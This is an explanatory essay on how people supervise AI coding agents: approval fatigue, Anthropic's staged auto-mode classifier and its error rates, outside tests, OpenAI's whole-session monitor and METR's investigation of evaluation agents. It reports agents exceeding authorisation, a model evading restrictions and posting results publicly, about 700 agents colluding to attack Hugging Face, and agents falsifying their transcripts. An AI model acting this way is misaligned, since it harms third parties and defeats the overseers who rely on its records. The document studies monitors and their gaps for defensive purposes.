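One objection to limits and charges is that they shut out people the project would want. A waiting charge deters anyone who would gain less from a submission than their waiting time is worth. Suppose a volunteer finds a bug whose repair would save users thousands of dollars, but would get only $20 worth of satisfaction from fixing it. If the fix is large enough to incur a two-hour wait, and the volunteer values time at $30 an hour, the wait costs $60 and the project loses the fix. A firm that wants to advertise its coding agent might willingly accept the same $60 cost.

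*Flow-by-Flow* answers that the right to submit work doesn't include a right to immediate processing. An overloaded institution already rations review by making everyone wait or by reading carelessly, and a newcomer whose work gets only a glance gains little from open access. The proposal also allows waivers for people who can't bear the wait because of disability, distance or low income, though somebody has to administer them.

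DataFusion's limit of three is much gentler than a waiting charge. It slows down a talented outsider with ten good ideas but doesn't affect a newcomer with one bug fix. The rule against unedited AI replies could be harsher on some newcomers, because people who aren't confident in English may rely on AI to write theirs. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which widely used AI detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers. DataFusion's reviewers judge for themselves whether a reply is unedited AI text. They may be more accurate than a detector, but they can make the same kind of mistake.

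Turning away too many newcomers would eventually worsen the shortage of reviewers, because reviewers need to know the code, and in an open-source project they usually learn it by contributing. Lamb plans to give most of his attention to people who use DataFusion and want to understand it better. He has to recognise them among first-time contributors, even though a polished first submission is no longer evidence of effort.

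## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A reviewer can reject a pull request before it affects anyone, but an agent can do damage while it is still working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists mistakes from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

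Agents also act often. Anthropic reports that each user prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session has about four prompts, or around 40 actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the harmful ones occur at random, about 4% of such sessions will contain at least one.

Users can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so the figure depends on Claude's judgment.

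### Harm spread over a sequence

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look reasonable. Suppose a company keeps 30 nightly backups of a database and tells an agent to stop a server from running out of space. Each time the disk fills up, the agent deletes the oldest backup. The first deletion is sensible because 29 backups remain, but if the nightly job has stopped making new ones, the thirtieth deletion leaves the company with none. A reviewer who sees only "delete the oldest backup" gets the same request 30 times and cannot tell that the last one would delete the only remaining backup.

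People can supervise an agent in three main ways.

| | Approval before each action | Approval by exception | Reading records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | One decision per action | One decision per escalated action | A search of the records, usually with software |
| Delay | The agent waits for every answer | The agent waits only for escalated actions | None while the agent works |
| What it can prevent | Harmful actions that the person recognises | Harmful actions that the software or the person recognises | Only a repetition |

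### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

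A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them closely. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting a job, which suggests that they read plans more closely than requests. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

Anthropic gathered stronger evidence in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research firm and gave a coding task. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. The full breakdown can be calculated from the published counts.

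| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

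The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mammogram readers have the same difficulty with rare targets.

The experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command had no consequences for them. Someone responsible for a company's customer database has more reason to check commands. Anthropic also designed and paid for the study, and did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked.

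### The staged classifier

Anthropic's replacement for most of these requests is called auto mode. An action can pass through these steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and some narrow actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which users can check and reverse with version control.
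3. A classifier examines everything else, including system commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the decision.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

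Most exceptions therefore go back to the agent, and a person sees only the cases where the agent keeps getting blocked or chooses to ask. This saves more labour than an ordinary confidence threshold does. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

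The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. But if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

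In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from the company's employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

The table applies the rates for real actions to 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The last row assumes that a person sees every action, and combines the testers' catch rate with the 3% of requests that Claude Code users normally refuse.

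| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| A person approving each action | 1.4 | 8.6 | about 299 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets through one more harmful action. Only about one in six of the remaining blocks is correct. A person spending ten seconds on each request would need 28 hours to review all 10,000 actions. Reviewing only the 48 blocked actions, at two minutes each, would take about an hour and a half, and auto mode passes few of them on to a person. Some of the person's 299 refusals would also be matters of preference, not false alarms.

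The 17% miss rate is the least certain figure. Nine misses out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%, or roughly one to three misses among the ten harmful actions. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss those too, its true miss rate is higher. As auto mode replaces permission requests, employees will refuse fewer actions and so supply fewer new examples, much as Meta loses labels when it replaces reviewers.

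In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not intend it to overwrite the project's history. People also find it difficult to decide how far an instruction extends, as the lawyers in the Redgrave comparison showed.

### Tests by outsiders

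*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode, without Anthropic's involvement, on 128 tasks deliberately written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files, which step 2 allows. Of the 160 that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

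At an 81% miss rate, about eight of the ten harmful actions in the example would go ahead. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests. But a team that gives its agents vague instructions shouldn't count on the 17%. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since this test in April, but nobody has published a repeat on the newer version.

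Anthropic commissioned two further tests. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret for the retest, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had already seen.

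In the second, Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

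Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety software flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode. The comparison also depends on how many sessions the software flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, there would be about six serious cases with manual approval and seven in auto mode, and auto mode would have no advantage.

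Nonetheless, by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### From approving to interrupting

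Many experienced users had stopped approving each step before auto mode became the default. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.)

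Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The data fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in another 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the common reasons involved danger, so the interruption rate is weak evidence that users would stop a harmful action.

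A user can interrupt a sequence of actions partway through, but usually can't react in time to stop a single command. Suppose an agent is deleting 30 backups. If it deletes one a day and the user notices after ten days, 20 survive. If it deletes them all with one command, the user has perhaps a second to react. Users may also stop watching during the longest turns. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

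Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These requests take little of the user's attention when the agent can detect its own uncertainty, but nothing prompts it to ask when it wrongly treats an action as permitted.

Approving a plan may be a better use of a person's time than approving its steps, because a plan shows where the steps lead. A reviewer who reads "Delete old backups whenever the disk is full" has an obvious reason to ask how many to keep, but none of the 30 separate requests would prompt that question. The agent may still depart from the plan, so a later check that it followed the plan is also needed.

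### Monitoring the whole sequence

OpenAI tried to build such a check after problems with a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model got past restrictions on its actions during limited internal use. In one case it posted its results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only in an internal chat. OpenAI suspended access to the model and concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

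OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole record of a session as it develops. If the record suggests that the model is evading a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and resume the session if the alarm was false. This applies approval by exception to a sequence of actions. Anthropic's classifier also has access to earlier actions, but it uses them to decide whether the next one should go ahead.

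Reading whole sequences takes much more computing. In a session of 1,000 actions, a monitor that rereads everything after each action will read 500,500 actions in total. If it runs only after every 50 actions, the total falls to 10,500, but up to 49 more actions can happen before the next check. An agent could delete all 30 backups in that gap. A sensible design would therefore check irreversible actions one at a time and review the whole sequence less often.

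OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by re-running a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only some of low severity. It gives no sample size, catch rate or false-alarm rate, and no outsider has published a check of the results. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Without the rates, outsiders cannot tell how many alarms a user has to handle, or whether users dismiss alarms as readily as they approved permission requests.

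OpenAI also said on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion in internal use of one model since restoring access several weeks earlier. In the same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company.

### Reading the records afterwards

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the events from the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

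The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators had perhaps 200 working hours between them.

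The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts, sorted messages into categories and picked out passages for people to inspect. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages, spot-checked the agents' work and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The agents' reports were too long and obscure to check thoroughly, so the investigators often had to rely on them.

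Some of the errors they caught were serious. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how the investigators framed the search. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

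The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading and described malicious behaviour too charitably. This resembles the problem of a model judge that shares the errors of the model it grades. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

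The investigators also said they could not establish several facts about the records:

- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only obvious tests of this kind, but skilful falsification would be hard to detect.
- METR judged it unlikely that agents had edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them, but couldn't exclude it.
- Some messages went through other channels, and many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main message board.
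- A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

Investigators' findings depend on which records they select as well as how they read them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the attack. That set was bound to make participation in the attack look more common than it was, since agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack were less likely to be included. OpenAI later added transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the board, and METR substantially revised its findings. To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

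METR's findings are more independent than the developers' figures for auto mode and sequence monitoring, but OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help.

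The report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. METR has also called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to how a developer trained the model and test whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the developer has to decide whether to keep similar agents running without yet knowing what went wrong.
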